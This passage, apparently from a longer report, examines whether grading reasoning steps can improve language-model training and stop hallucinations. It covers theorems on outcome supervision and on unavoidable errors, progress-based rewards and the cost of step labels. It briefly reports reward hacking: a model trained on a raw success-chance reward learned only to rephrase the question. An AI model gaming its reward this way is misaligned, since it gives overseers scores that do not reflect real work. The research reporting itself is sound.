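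Their method turns totals into step rewards. The learner considers many candidate rules for scoring steps and picks the one whose scores, added up over each solution, best match the observed totals. It then uses this rule to fill in the missing step rewards, and hands the completed data to any algorithm designed for process supervision. The rule's error in predicting the average total reward of a new way of solving problems is at most a constant times

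H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where n is the number of solutions, M the number of candidate rules, δ the probability that the guarantee fails, and C a measure of coverage. For a given error, the data requirement grows with H³, so solutions twice as long may need eight times as many examples. This is what "up to polynomial factors" means: outcome supervision may cost more by some power of the length, but the cost does not double with every extra step.

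Coverage describes how well the old solutions represent the steps that the improved model will take. If the new model takes a step in a given situation twice as often as the old solutions do, the ratio for that step is 2, and C is the largest such ratio. Suppose a task consists of ten independent choices between two options, the old solutions choose at random, and the best policy always picks the first option. Each correct choice appears in half of the old solutions, so C is 2, but all ten appear together in only one of every 1,024. Jia and colleagues show that outcome supervision depends on C, as process supervision does. Researchers had feared that it would depend on how rarely the complete sequence appears.

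The proof has to rule out errors that cancel. A rule could overrate the first half of a solution and underrate the second by the same amount, so the total still looks right. But if many solutions pass through the same intermediate situation, the data contains different combinations of first and second halves, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

That argument works less well for written text. A language model's situation includes everything it has written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. In the ten-choice example, the situation before the last choice would include the previous nine, and C would rise to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that generate text token by token, coverage of steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little unless the data already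 contains many solutions like the best ones.

It also applies only to data collected in advance, whereas R1-Zero learned from new answers that it wrote during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies that situation. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a related measure of coverage is small. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step feedback, the number grows roughly with d². Nobody has shown that ordinary reasoning tasks resemble this problem.

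For factual errors, the theorem's most important assumption is that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. In the earlier example of the imaginary library, correcting the arithmetic leaves two false statements in a five-step answer. If each correct step is worth 0.2, the outcome under this assumption is 0.6, but a program that checks only the total number of books would award 1. The theorem therefore does not cover right answers with wrong reasoning, which are the main reason to worry about final-answer rewards. It also concerns only the number of examples, not the computation needed to learn from them, and does not apply where there is no outcome to measure.

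### Move 37 and steps that people would reject

Step grading could also hold back a model that reasons better than its graders. Jeremy Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, made this argument in 2023 with an example from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that expert commentators suspected a mistake, but the move proved strong and AlphaGo won. Kahn argued that human graders would have marked the move down, so a program trained on their grades would have learned not to play it.

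Guo and colleagues had a similar worry that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so they skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions. R1-Zero's results make that worry plausible.

The case for rewarding only the final answer is strongest where graders can judge a step only by how familiar it looks. Nobody could prove that AlphaGo's Move 37 was good by looking at the board, because its value depended on the next hundred moves. The case is weaker for proofs, because a competent reader can check whether a surprising line follows from the lines above it. It is also weaker for invented facts, because a made-up date is wrong even if the final answer is right.

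AlphaGo is also a poor example of ignoring intermediate steps because, as Guo and colleagues point out, its success relied on a value model, which estimates from an unfinished game how likely the program is to win. They tried to build a similar system for language, using a value model to guide a search through possible reasoning steps, but could not get it to keep improving. They attribute this to the vast number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training an accurate value model. Still, AlphaGo shows that a system can evaluate intermediate steps without relying on human approval.

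### Rewarding progress instead of approval

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, applied this idea to mathematical reasoning. They reward a step for making a correct final answer more likely, whether or not the step looks sensible. To measure progress, they have a language model, the "prover", complete the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If 8 of 20 completions from before the step reach the right answer, and 13 of 20 from after it do, the step's progress is 0.65 − 0.40 = +0.25. A step that lowers the success rate gets a negative score. They then train a reward model, a "process advantage verifier", to predict these scores so that they don't need to run the completions every time.

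The score measures the change in the chance of success because the raw chance can be misleading. Success is still likely after a useless step from a promising position, and may be unlikely after an excellent step from a poor one. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding improvement, measured under any policy, leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding the raw chance of success can favour the wrong policy, which in their counterexample loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

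If the prover is the model in training, the step rewards add nothing to the final-answer reward. A very weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so neither one's results distinguish useful steps from useless ones. For example, suppose a step raises a model's chance of success from 20% to 30%. If the prover gets four tries and needs only one correct answer, its chance would rise from 59% to 76%, which makes the step's value easier to see. With 32 tries, it would succeed more than 99.9% of the time with or without the step, so the step would appear worthless.

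Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH problems with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A search that used the scores to repeatedly extend the most promising partial solutions was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome-supervised reward model to choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Part of the accuracy gain came from searching step by step, since using the new scores only to choose among complete solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model produced a gain of about 4%.

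They also used progress as a reward in reinforcement learning, added to the reward for the final answer. This raised accuracy by more than 6% over final-answer rewards alone and needed a fifth to a sixth as many training samples. Earlier attempts with automatically labelled step rewards had gained only 1–2%. A prover with 2 billion parameters worked best even for training the 9-billion-parameter model, so the grader did not have to be stronger than the model it trained. The trained models also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

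These results answer Kahn's objection and weaken DeepSeek's, because nobody has to decide whether a step looks right. Reward hacking is still a risk, since the progress scores come from a learned model. The reinforcement-learning tests also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the raw chance of success under a strong prover, the model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Rephrasing doesn't lower a strong prover's chance of success, so the model kept getting high scores.

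Progress is also a poor measure of truth. Setlur and colleagues reject the view that step rewards should mainly measure correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. In the library example, the invented date for the librarian doesn't affect the number of books, so its progress would be about zero, the same as for a true but irrelevant date. A progress reward can therefore train a model to reach correct answers more often without penalizing invented details.

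### Training reports from 2026

DeepSeek's more recent training method is close to the one it used for R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, again by reinforcement learning with groups of answers. When answers are easy to check, the reward comes from fixed rules or test cases. For harder cases, the model itself scores responses against a written rubric. DeepSeek then trains a single model to match the predictions of more than ten specialists on text that the single model has written. This stage gives feedback on every token, but the feedback measures agreement with the specialists, not whether a statement is true.

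The report describes no separate step grader in this training process. Unlike R1, the model learns to grade as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring "highly robust" and requires few human annotations.

DeepSeek does use step checking when it tests the model on formal mathematics. In the most computation-heavy setup, the model writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them itself and discards those that fail. The surviving proofs guide a second attempt in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every inference. A solution counts only if the strict verifier accepts it. This verifier grades steps by fixed rules, so most of the objections to learned graders don't apply to it.

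Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used intermediate rewards for a different purpose: to help Kimi K2.5 discover early in training how to divide a task among several copies of itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the coordinating model earned a reward for the result of the task, plus smaller ones for saving time by working in parallel and for making sure that all the copies finished. Moonshot gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for the result, so that the model could not gain by creating pointless parallel work.

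Two developers are too few to show what the whole field does. But both cases fit the view that intermediate rewards are useful as a temporary aid or where a strict checker exists, and that training should otherwise reward only the final answer.

### Texts with no final answer

Final-answer rewards can penalize a factual error when the fact is the answer. If a user asks only when the librarian started work, a program can compare the reply with the recorded date. Guo and colleagues found that a language model could also make this comparison reliably when it had a reference answer and the reply was at most a sentence long. The approach worked less well for long-form writing, where they could not define correctness as clearly. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used human-written examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

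Training on checkable problems does not fully make up for this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared rewards from answer checkers and learned models, using both mathematical and open-ended prompts. On open-ended tasks, training with an answer checker soon stopped helping, whichever prompts the researchers used, and further gains required a learned reward model. Those gains depend on the preferences built into the reward models and judges, which may rate a persuasive false answer above a dull but true one.

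A developer could still give a single mark to a one-page biography with 30 factual claims, for instance by passing it only if every claim is true. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, only about 21% of such biographies would pass. A failing mark would not show which claims were false, and training would discourage the true claims along with the false ones. Marking each claim separately would solve that problem, but it would be process supervision, with a fact-checker grading each step.

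## The case that grading steps cannot remove every false claim

A fact-checker who grades each claim in a biography has to know the facts or look them up. The step graders of 2023 didn't have to do either, because they judged each line of a solution from the problem and the lines above it. Critics soon asked what such a grader could do about a false statement that involves no bad reasoning. Theorists have since proved several results about when language models must produce falsehoods. These results are not about process supervision, so applying them to step grading requires a further argument.

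### The doubts of 2023

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Ben Winters, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told CNBC he doubted that the method alone would do much about misinformation and incorrect results when people used it "in the wild" (EPIC, 2023). He wanted to examine the full dataset and asked whether OpenAI intended to use its findings in its products. OpenAI partly met his request for data by releasing its step labels with the announcement. But the labels covered only mathematics, so they couldn't show what would happen when people asked a chatbot about other subjects.

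Repeating a point that other researchers had made, Jeremy Kahn wrote in *Fortune* (2023) that process supervision might correct only errors of logic, and that it was unclear whether it would help with made-up quotations and inaccurate citations. In legal writing, for example, a model might cite a nonexistent case in which a court enforced a certain kind of oral contract, note that the client has such a contract, and conclude that the client will probably win. The conclusion follows from the earlier steps, so a grader that checks only logic would accept it.

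Kahn also cited a proof by computer scientists at the Hebrew University and the company AI21 Labs that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will make it do so. Less likely behaviours need longer prompts. If training only makes false statements rarer, a determined user could therefore still prompt the model to produce them. The proof does not estimate how often a model would mislead someone who asks an ordinary question.

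Others thought the problem was more fundamental than the choice of feedback. The linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2023), "This isn't fixable." She argued that language models only ever make things up, and that their text is correct only by chance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted in June 2023 that within about two years people would no longer talk about hallucinations.

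Both views now look too strong. In May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues still described confident falsehoods as a problem in the best models (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). But DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which chance can't explain. A theory of hallucination has to explain why models are reliable about some things and unreliable about others.

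### Writing a statement and judging one

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that writing valid statements should be at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, because a model that reliably writes valid statements must in effect have ruled out the invalid alternatives. A model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will therefore also write false ones.

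To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors. They then imagine a test that draws half its statements from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half at random from the E errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the model would write a statement with a probability above 1/E, its verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". The result is

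error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, the misclassification rate is its share of wrong verdicts on the test, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The proof treats statements above and below the 1/E threshold separately. Above it, each misclassified statement is an error that the model writes with a probability of more than 1/E. The test draws that error with a probability of only 1/(2E), so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the threshold, each misclassified statement is a valid one to which the model assigns a low probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often, in total, as they occur in the training text. At most V of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements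 can make up only a small part of what the model writes there, and the rest must be errors.

For a birthday that never appears in the training text, one of the 365 possible statements is valid and 364 are errors. Nothing in the text favours any date, so suppose that the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as invalid. That is wrong for the valid statements, which make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

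Miscalibration has a narrower meaning here than in the weather-forecast example. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements fall above the threshold and how often those in the training text do. Pretraining tends to make this difference small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached its best point. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning.

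The same inequality also applies to errors that better reasoning can fix. A model that predicts each word from only the two before it can't know whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. On an even mix of "he" and "she" sentences, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a similar error in modern models. Step grading could plausibly reduce errors of this kind. A birthday that never appeared in the training data is different because the model has nothing to reason from.

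### Facts that appear only once

A base model's minimum error rate depends on how many facts it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate that number with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey belong to species that the observers saw only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species missing from the survey. Likewise, if a fifth of the training statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people missing from the training data. The singleton rate is the share of statements that concern these one-time people.

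The number of facts a model has seen only once matters to the result because it indicates how much is missing from the training text. The result does not mean that models get those facts wrong, since a model could memorise all of them.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. For any training method that starts from N examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

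error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the correct answer and "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong birthdays per person, 2/E is about half a percentage point. The table shows the bound with δ at zero. Its last column comes from a companion result, which guarantees that some efficient and calibrated method does no worse than the figure given.

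| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Minimum error rate | Achievable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | No useful bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The minimum rises down the table because a larger sample gives a more certain estimate, not because extra data does harm. The calculation holds the singleton rate at 20%, although more text about the same people would lower that rate. With 100 million examples, the two bounds are about two percentage points apart. The method behind the last column memorises every answer in the training text and guesses at random about everyone else. For large samples, no calibrated method can do much better.

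The proof relies mainly on the fact that unseen birthdays have no influence on training. We can therefore imagine choosing them at random after training has finished. Whatever the model has learned, each date it gives for one of these birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Real facts are less tidy than the theorem assumes. A person's name may hint at a nationality or a decade of birth, which makes some guesses better than chance, and training text contains mistakes that a model can repeat. The 20% is also an illustration, not a measurement of any training set. But the theorem does explain why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong and often invent one for an obscure academic.

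### Facts that do not fit in memory

A model might still make things up even if it had seen every fact. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this possibility by treating every claim outside the training set as false. The model never has to guess, because it can reject whatever it does not remember. The only remaining obstacle is its limited room to store the facts.

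In their setup, a small number of facts are scattered at random among a vast number of plausible claims, and the model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Training uses the usual penalty, which grows steeply as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. They prove that the minimum memory per fact, in bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the confidence scores of facts and those of false claims, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

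One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to become unsure about all of them. The optimal strategy turns out to be stranger. The model gives every fact the same high confidence and most false claims a confidence of zero, but it gives the remaining false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, the share of false claims in this last group is

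q = 2^(−b)

A model that stores four bits per fact accepts one false claim in 16, and one that stores ten bits accepts one in 1,024. Each additional bit halves the share of false claims accepted. As the number of plausible claims grows without limit, a model with finite memory cannot reduce that share to zero unless it also rejects every fact.

These false claims have the same score as the facts, so no score threshold can separate the two. A system that gives yes-or-no verdicts can accept fewer false claims by rejecting more facts. With about four bits per fact, it can accept every fact and one false claim in 16, or it can reject half the facts and accept only about one false claim in 1,000. Guo and Li note that this limit holds however the system reaches its verdict, even through a chain of verification steps. More checking based on the same stored information can therefore make a model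 more cautious without giving it any new information.

The researchers tested the theory by training very small language models on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as the true ones, and the models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. The researchers then adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 random numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). It used 14–22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but had no measurable effect on the tradeoff. In the small models, putting more weight on recognising true strings sharply increased the number of false ones they accepted.

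These experiments measured how models judge claims they are given, not how often a chatbot would write such claims unprompted. It is also hard to say how much memory a large model devotes to any one kind of fact. Guo and Li suggest it may be far less than billions of parameters would imply, because training discourages pure memorisation and because language and reasoning also take up space. On their account, a search engine or database helps because the model no longer has to store the facts itself.

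### An argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reach the broadest conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a language model broadly enough to include any computer program that takes a question and eventually returns an answer. They assume that every possible question has one correct answer, given by a "ground truth" function, and they count any other answer as a hallucination.

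Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some collection and all the questions, and write down every answer. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on.

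| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

Every model now gets at least one question wrong. If questions can have more than two possible answers, a small change to the setup makes every model get infinitely many wrong. The correct answer to question 50, for example, must differ from the answers the first 50 models gave to it. Model 50 then gets question 50 and every later question wrong.

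The argument applies to a model in any state of training, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no language model can prevent itself from hallucinating, even by writing out its reasoning or verifying its answers. They add that a group of models working together is in effect one larger model. By the same logic, a language model and a learned step grader form a single program, so the theorem covers them too.

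This generality makes the result hard to apply. The correct answers in the proof are constructed solely to contradict the models, so the theorem shows that each model errs in some imaginable world, not that it errs in the actual one. A pocket calculator that answers 11 to "3 + 8" is wrong in a world where the ground truth assigns that question another answer, but that is no reason to avoid using it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar reply by describing a program that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator with a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

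Xu and colleagues concede that a model makes no errors if it refuses every question outside its training data, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives extra information from a database or search engine. They also give more practical examples of tasks that take too long to compute. There are more than a million 20-letter strings that use only A and B, and each additional letter doubles the number. A model asked to list them all must eventually fail if its running time grows more slowly than the list. But this has little to do with invented quotations, and a well-behaved model could reply that the list is too long.

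The proof also does not show how often errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem, then shows that the error rate can still be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose half of all questions are one line long, a quarter are two lines long, an eighth are three lines long, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 lines makes infinitely many errors, but users would encounter one only about once in a million questions.

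To reach a low error rate, Suzuki and colleagues' method needs enough good training data and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be. They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the training method, not computability. This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues. But because Suzuki and colleagues assume no pattern in the correct answers, the data must cover almost everything that people are likely to ask, and it does not cover obscure birthdays and minor court cases that well. Their result does not conflict with the singleton theorem, because it holds where that theorem also predicts few errors.

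### Why only base models must err

Kalai and colleagues include a miscalibration term, δ, in their bounds. They regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, whose training keeps δ small. Later training can make it large. Suppose that 80% of the training text's answers to questions about a group of obscure people are dates and 20% are "I don't know." A model that always says "I don't know" about these people is badly miscalibrated in this sense, with a δ of 0.8. The lower bound on its error rate is slightly below zero, which is consistent with its making no errors.

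Process supervision normally takes place after pretraining, so the theorems about base models don't prove that it must fail. If grading steps taught a model to withhold every claim it was likely to get wrong, that would satisfy the weaker reading of "eliminate", which only requires the model to avoid confident false statements. But OpenAI acknowledges that later training has not fully removed hallucinations, and attributes this mainly to exams and benchmarks that reward guessing.

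On the strict reading, the model must also answer the question. If it has not seen a person's birthday, no amount of later training can enable it to give the date unless somebody supplies it.

### A step grader that lacks the fact

Kalai and colleagues do not analyse step graders, so extending their argument to graders requires a small inference. To grade a factual step, a grader has to decide whether the statement is valid, which is the same task that limits the model. If the grader has never seen the birthday either, nothing it has learned can favour the true date. The singleton theorem covers any method that starts from the same N examples, so it still applies after a grader is added if the grader learned all its facts from those examples.

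Sampling more answers doesn't help a grader that lacks the fact. Suppose the model guesses a date at random 1,860 times, as many attempts as the generator made at each problem in Lightman and colleagues' study. There is a 99.4% chance that the true date is among the guesses, but the grader has only a 1 in 365 chance of picking it. The reward model in that study could pick out even a rare correct solution because a correct solution contains evidence of its own correctness, which a bare date lacks.

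Rewarding the grader's choice during training could even make the error harder to notice, because the model would learn to give whichever date the grader happened to choose and repeat it consistently. Some methods for detecting hallucinations rely on inconsistent answers. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SelfCheckGPT, which puts the same question to the model several times and treats contradictory answers as a warning sign.

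A grader can still be useful if it has information that the model lacks. It may have learned from other texts, have more memory, or be a person with a reference book. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the large reward models had little such advantage, because they and the generator were both built from the GPT-4 base model. The argument doesn't apply to graders that look up evidence, since neither the grader nor the model needs to have memorized the fact.

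A grader that doesn't know a person's birthday may still recognise that the model doesn't know it either, and reward the model for saying so. This loses almost no correct answers when the model never saw the birthday in training, because a guess would be right only once in 365 times. It loses more when the model half-remembers the facts. If the model is right on 60% of such facts, a grader that rejects them all removes 60 true statements along with every 40 false ones.

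Karbasi and colleagues also consider a hallucination detector that sees an endless series of true statements and must eventually settle on whether a language model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is impossible for most collections of possible worlds. Roughly, a detector that has seen only true statements often can't tell whether an unfamiliar statement is false or just hasn't come up yet. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, it can always reach the right answer eventually.

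This is encouraging for process supervision, because step labels mark incorrect steps as well as correct ones. But the proof assumes that the labelled examples eventually include every possible statement, and it sets no limit on how long the detector may take to succeed. For a fact that follows no pattern, the detector may succeed only because the answer was already among its labelled examples. Any finite set of labels will omit most of the obscure dates and citations.

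A model can also give a false answer when it has the relevant knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In one illustration, the model must choose whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The strong association between relativity and Einstein can outweigh the "not". Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, tested without web search and required to reply with only a name, gave wrong answers between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

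A second set of 500 questions dealt with everyday decisions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there to be washed, but the short distance suggests walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The question and common knowledge provided everything needed to correct these answers, so a step grader would not lack the necessary information, as it would with an unseen birthday. It could still miss the mistakes if it judged steps inaccurately, and a grader trained on similar text may make the same associations as the model.

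## What step labels cost and whether machines can supply them

Developers train a step grader on examples of steps marked right or wrong, and in the first studies people did the marking. OpenAI's labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels over 101,599 solutions, or about eleven per solution. Lightman and colleagues kept about 800,000 of these, covering 75,000 solutions, after dropping labels used only for quality control and those where the labeller could not complete the task.

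### Labelling by hand

OpenAI's first procedure wasted much of the labellers' time. They judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. Many of the resulting solutions contained sensible steps but made no progress, and this phase supplied only about 5% of the data. Afterwards, labellers received finished solutions and stopped at the first wrong step.

Before this second phase, each labeller judged 30 test solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of the ten rounds that followed, and removed labellers whose performance fell too far.

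DeepMind ran a much smaller study and had similar trouble finding good raters. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake, and only 21 got at least three out of four right. A fifth of the training problems were then labelled by two people, and on these, four of the 21 agreed with the other raters less than 75% of the time. Dropping those four removed 21% of the training data and left 9,856 step labels. The remaining raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. These were grade-school problems, and the raters had a reference solution. Finding reliable raters for medical or legal answers would presumably be harder.

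Neither team's account of the labelling includes a price. Lightman and colleagues call the process expensive, and Uesato and colleagues mention a policy of paying at least a living wage. Three other projects give some idea of the cost:

- To build *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning for process-supervised reward models, researchers paid annotators $2 per question. Each question took about ten minutes, which works out at $12 an hour.
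- For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of graders for agents that operate computers, six graduate students and three experienced reviewers spent about 800 hours. They judged whole attempts at a task, not single steps.
- *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human judgement about which of two summaries is better cost $0.67, compared with $0.06 for the same judgement from GPT-4. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the annotators.

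If each of OpenAI's 101,599 solutions had taken ten minutes to label at $12 an hour, the labelling would have taken about 17,000 hours and cost about $200,000. This is only a rough estimate, since the two tasks differ, but a large AI company could easily afford it. Specialists paid $240 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, would cost about $4 million for the same number of hours.

The expense also recurs, because a grader works best on solutions like those it was trained on. OpenAI's labels describe mistakes made by a GPT-4 model, and other models make different ones. A model also changes as it trains, so its grader can become less accurate and need new labels.

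### Finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labeller with repeated sampling. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, the method has a language model finish the solution several times from that point and compares each final answer with the known one. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is "good" if at least one does. If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is "good". Setlur and colleagues later sampled completions in the same way to measure progress.

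Wang and colleagues trained their reward models using eight completions per step and hard labels. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without any human step labels. In reinforcement learning, rewarding Mistral-7B at every step raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an outcome-supervised reward model. When the process-supervised reward model chose among 256 answers from the model trained with step rewards, it did slightly worse than a majority vote (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being too weak for the improved model.

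To check the labels, they marked 160 steps by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time, and the match got worse with more completions. If a step is wrong but the model corrects the error in 10% of its completions, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four completions succeeds and the bad step counts as good. With eight completions, the chance is 57%. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a step is correct but the model can finish the problem only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail and the good step counts as bad. Soft labels partly avoid the first problem, and they came closer to the human judgements as the number of completions grew. But a soft label of 0.1 could still mean either a wrong step or a correct step in a hard problem.

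Sampling so many completions takes a lot of computing. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 runs of the model. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the computing needed with a method called OmegaPRM. It looks only for the first error in a solution, since OpenAI had shown that a grader can learn from labels that stop there.

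Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 7. OmegaPRM runs eight completions from the end of step 5. Some reach the right answer, so the method assumes the first five steps are sound and searches the rest. All completions from the ends of steps 7 and 8 fail, but some from the end of step 6 succeed, so OmegaPRM labels step 7 as the first error. These four checks take 32 runs instead of the 80 needed to check every step, and the saving grows with the length of the solution. The method in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) needs even fewer checks because it chooses the starting point based on the problem's difficulty, which strongly correlates with where the first error falls.

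This search depends on every check being right. If the model recovers from the mistake at step 7 in even one of the completions from step 8, the method will look for the error after step 8 and mark step 7 as correct.

Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM is 75 times as efficient as labelling every step, because the same amount of computing produced 15 million labelled examples instead of 200,000. Most of this gain comes from storing the completions, each of which is a solution that the method can search for errors, and only a small part comes from the binary search. The figure doesn't measure how much a grader learns from the examples, and the team trained on only 1.5 million of them.

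A grader trained on OmegaPRM's labels raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems only about two percentage points above a plain majority vote. The model's accuracy was 51% on its own, 67.2% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 69.4% with the grader. A grader trained on OpenAI's human labels reached 67.6% in the same test.

### A harmless falsehood gets a good label

Completion labels have a more basic limitation for factual errors, because they measure whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether it is true. In the earlier library example, the librarian's invented date has no effect on how often completions reach the right number of books. A model that can do the arithmetic succeeds eight times out of eight, so the invented date gets a perfect label, as does the false statement that local families donated the books.

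A grader trained on these labels would be shown invented dates as examples of good steps. Adding completions doesn't help, because the label would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Human labellers might also have missed the date, but they were at least instructed to judge whether each step was correct.

Completion labels also require a known final answer, so they cannot be used for biographies and other long factual texts. Luo and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of OmegaPRM and say that open-ended tasks would need a different method. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, also notes that these labels remain "anchored to the final target". It describes obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for process-supervised reward models.

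### A language model as judge

A strong language model can also label a solution by reading it and identifying the first mistake. This method needs no known answer, and it checks directly whether each step is correct. It also takes far less text than completions do. According to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a full solution in its data averaged 625 tokens (words or word fragments), and a judge model's critique averaged about 1,920. Completions start at different points in a solution, so they average half its length. The table applies these figures to a solution with ten steps.

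| Labelling method | Runs of the model | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Eight completions from every step | 80 | about 25,000 |
| Binary search with eight completions per check | 32 | about 10,000 |
| One critique by a judge | 1 | about 1,900 |
| Completions from every step and a critique | 81 | about 26,900 |

A judge is usually a larger model than the one that writes completions, so each of its tokens costs more, but having it read a solution once should generally still cost less than finishing the solution 80 times.

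*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared reward models trained on completion labels, a judge's labels and OpenAI's human labels by testing how well they found the first wrong step in a solution. The human labels gave the best results with the least data. The judge's labels came second, and completion labels came last despite having the largest dataset. When the team applied completions and a judge to the same solutions, the judge's labels worked better on hard problems, although completion labels did well on grade-school ones.

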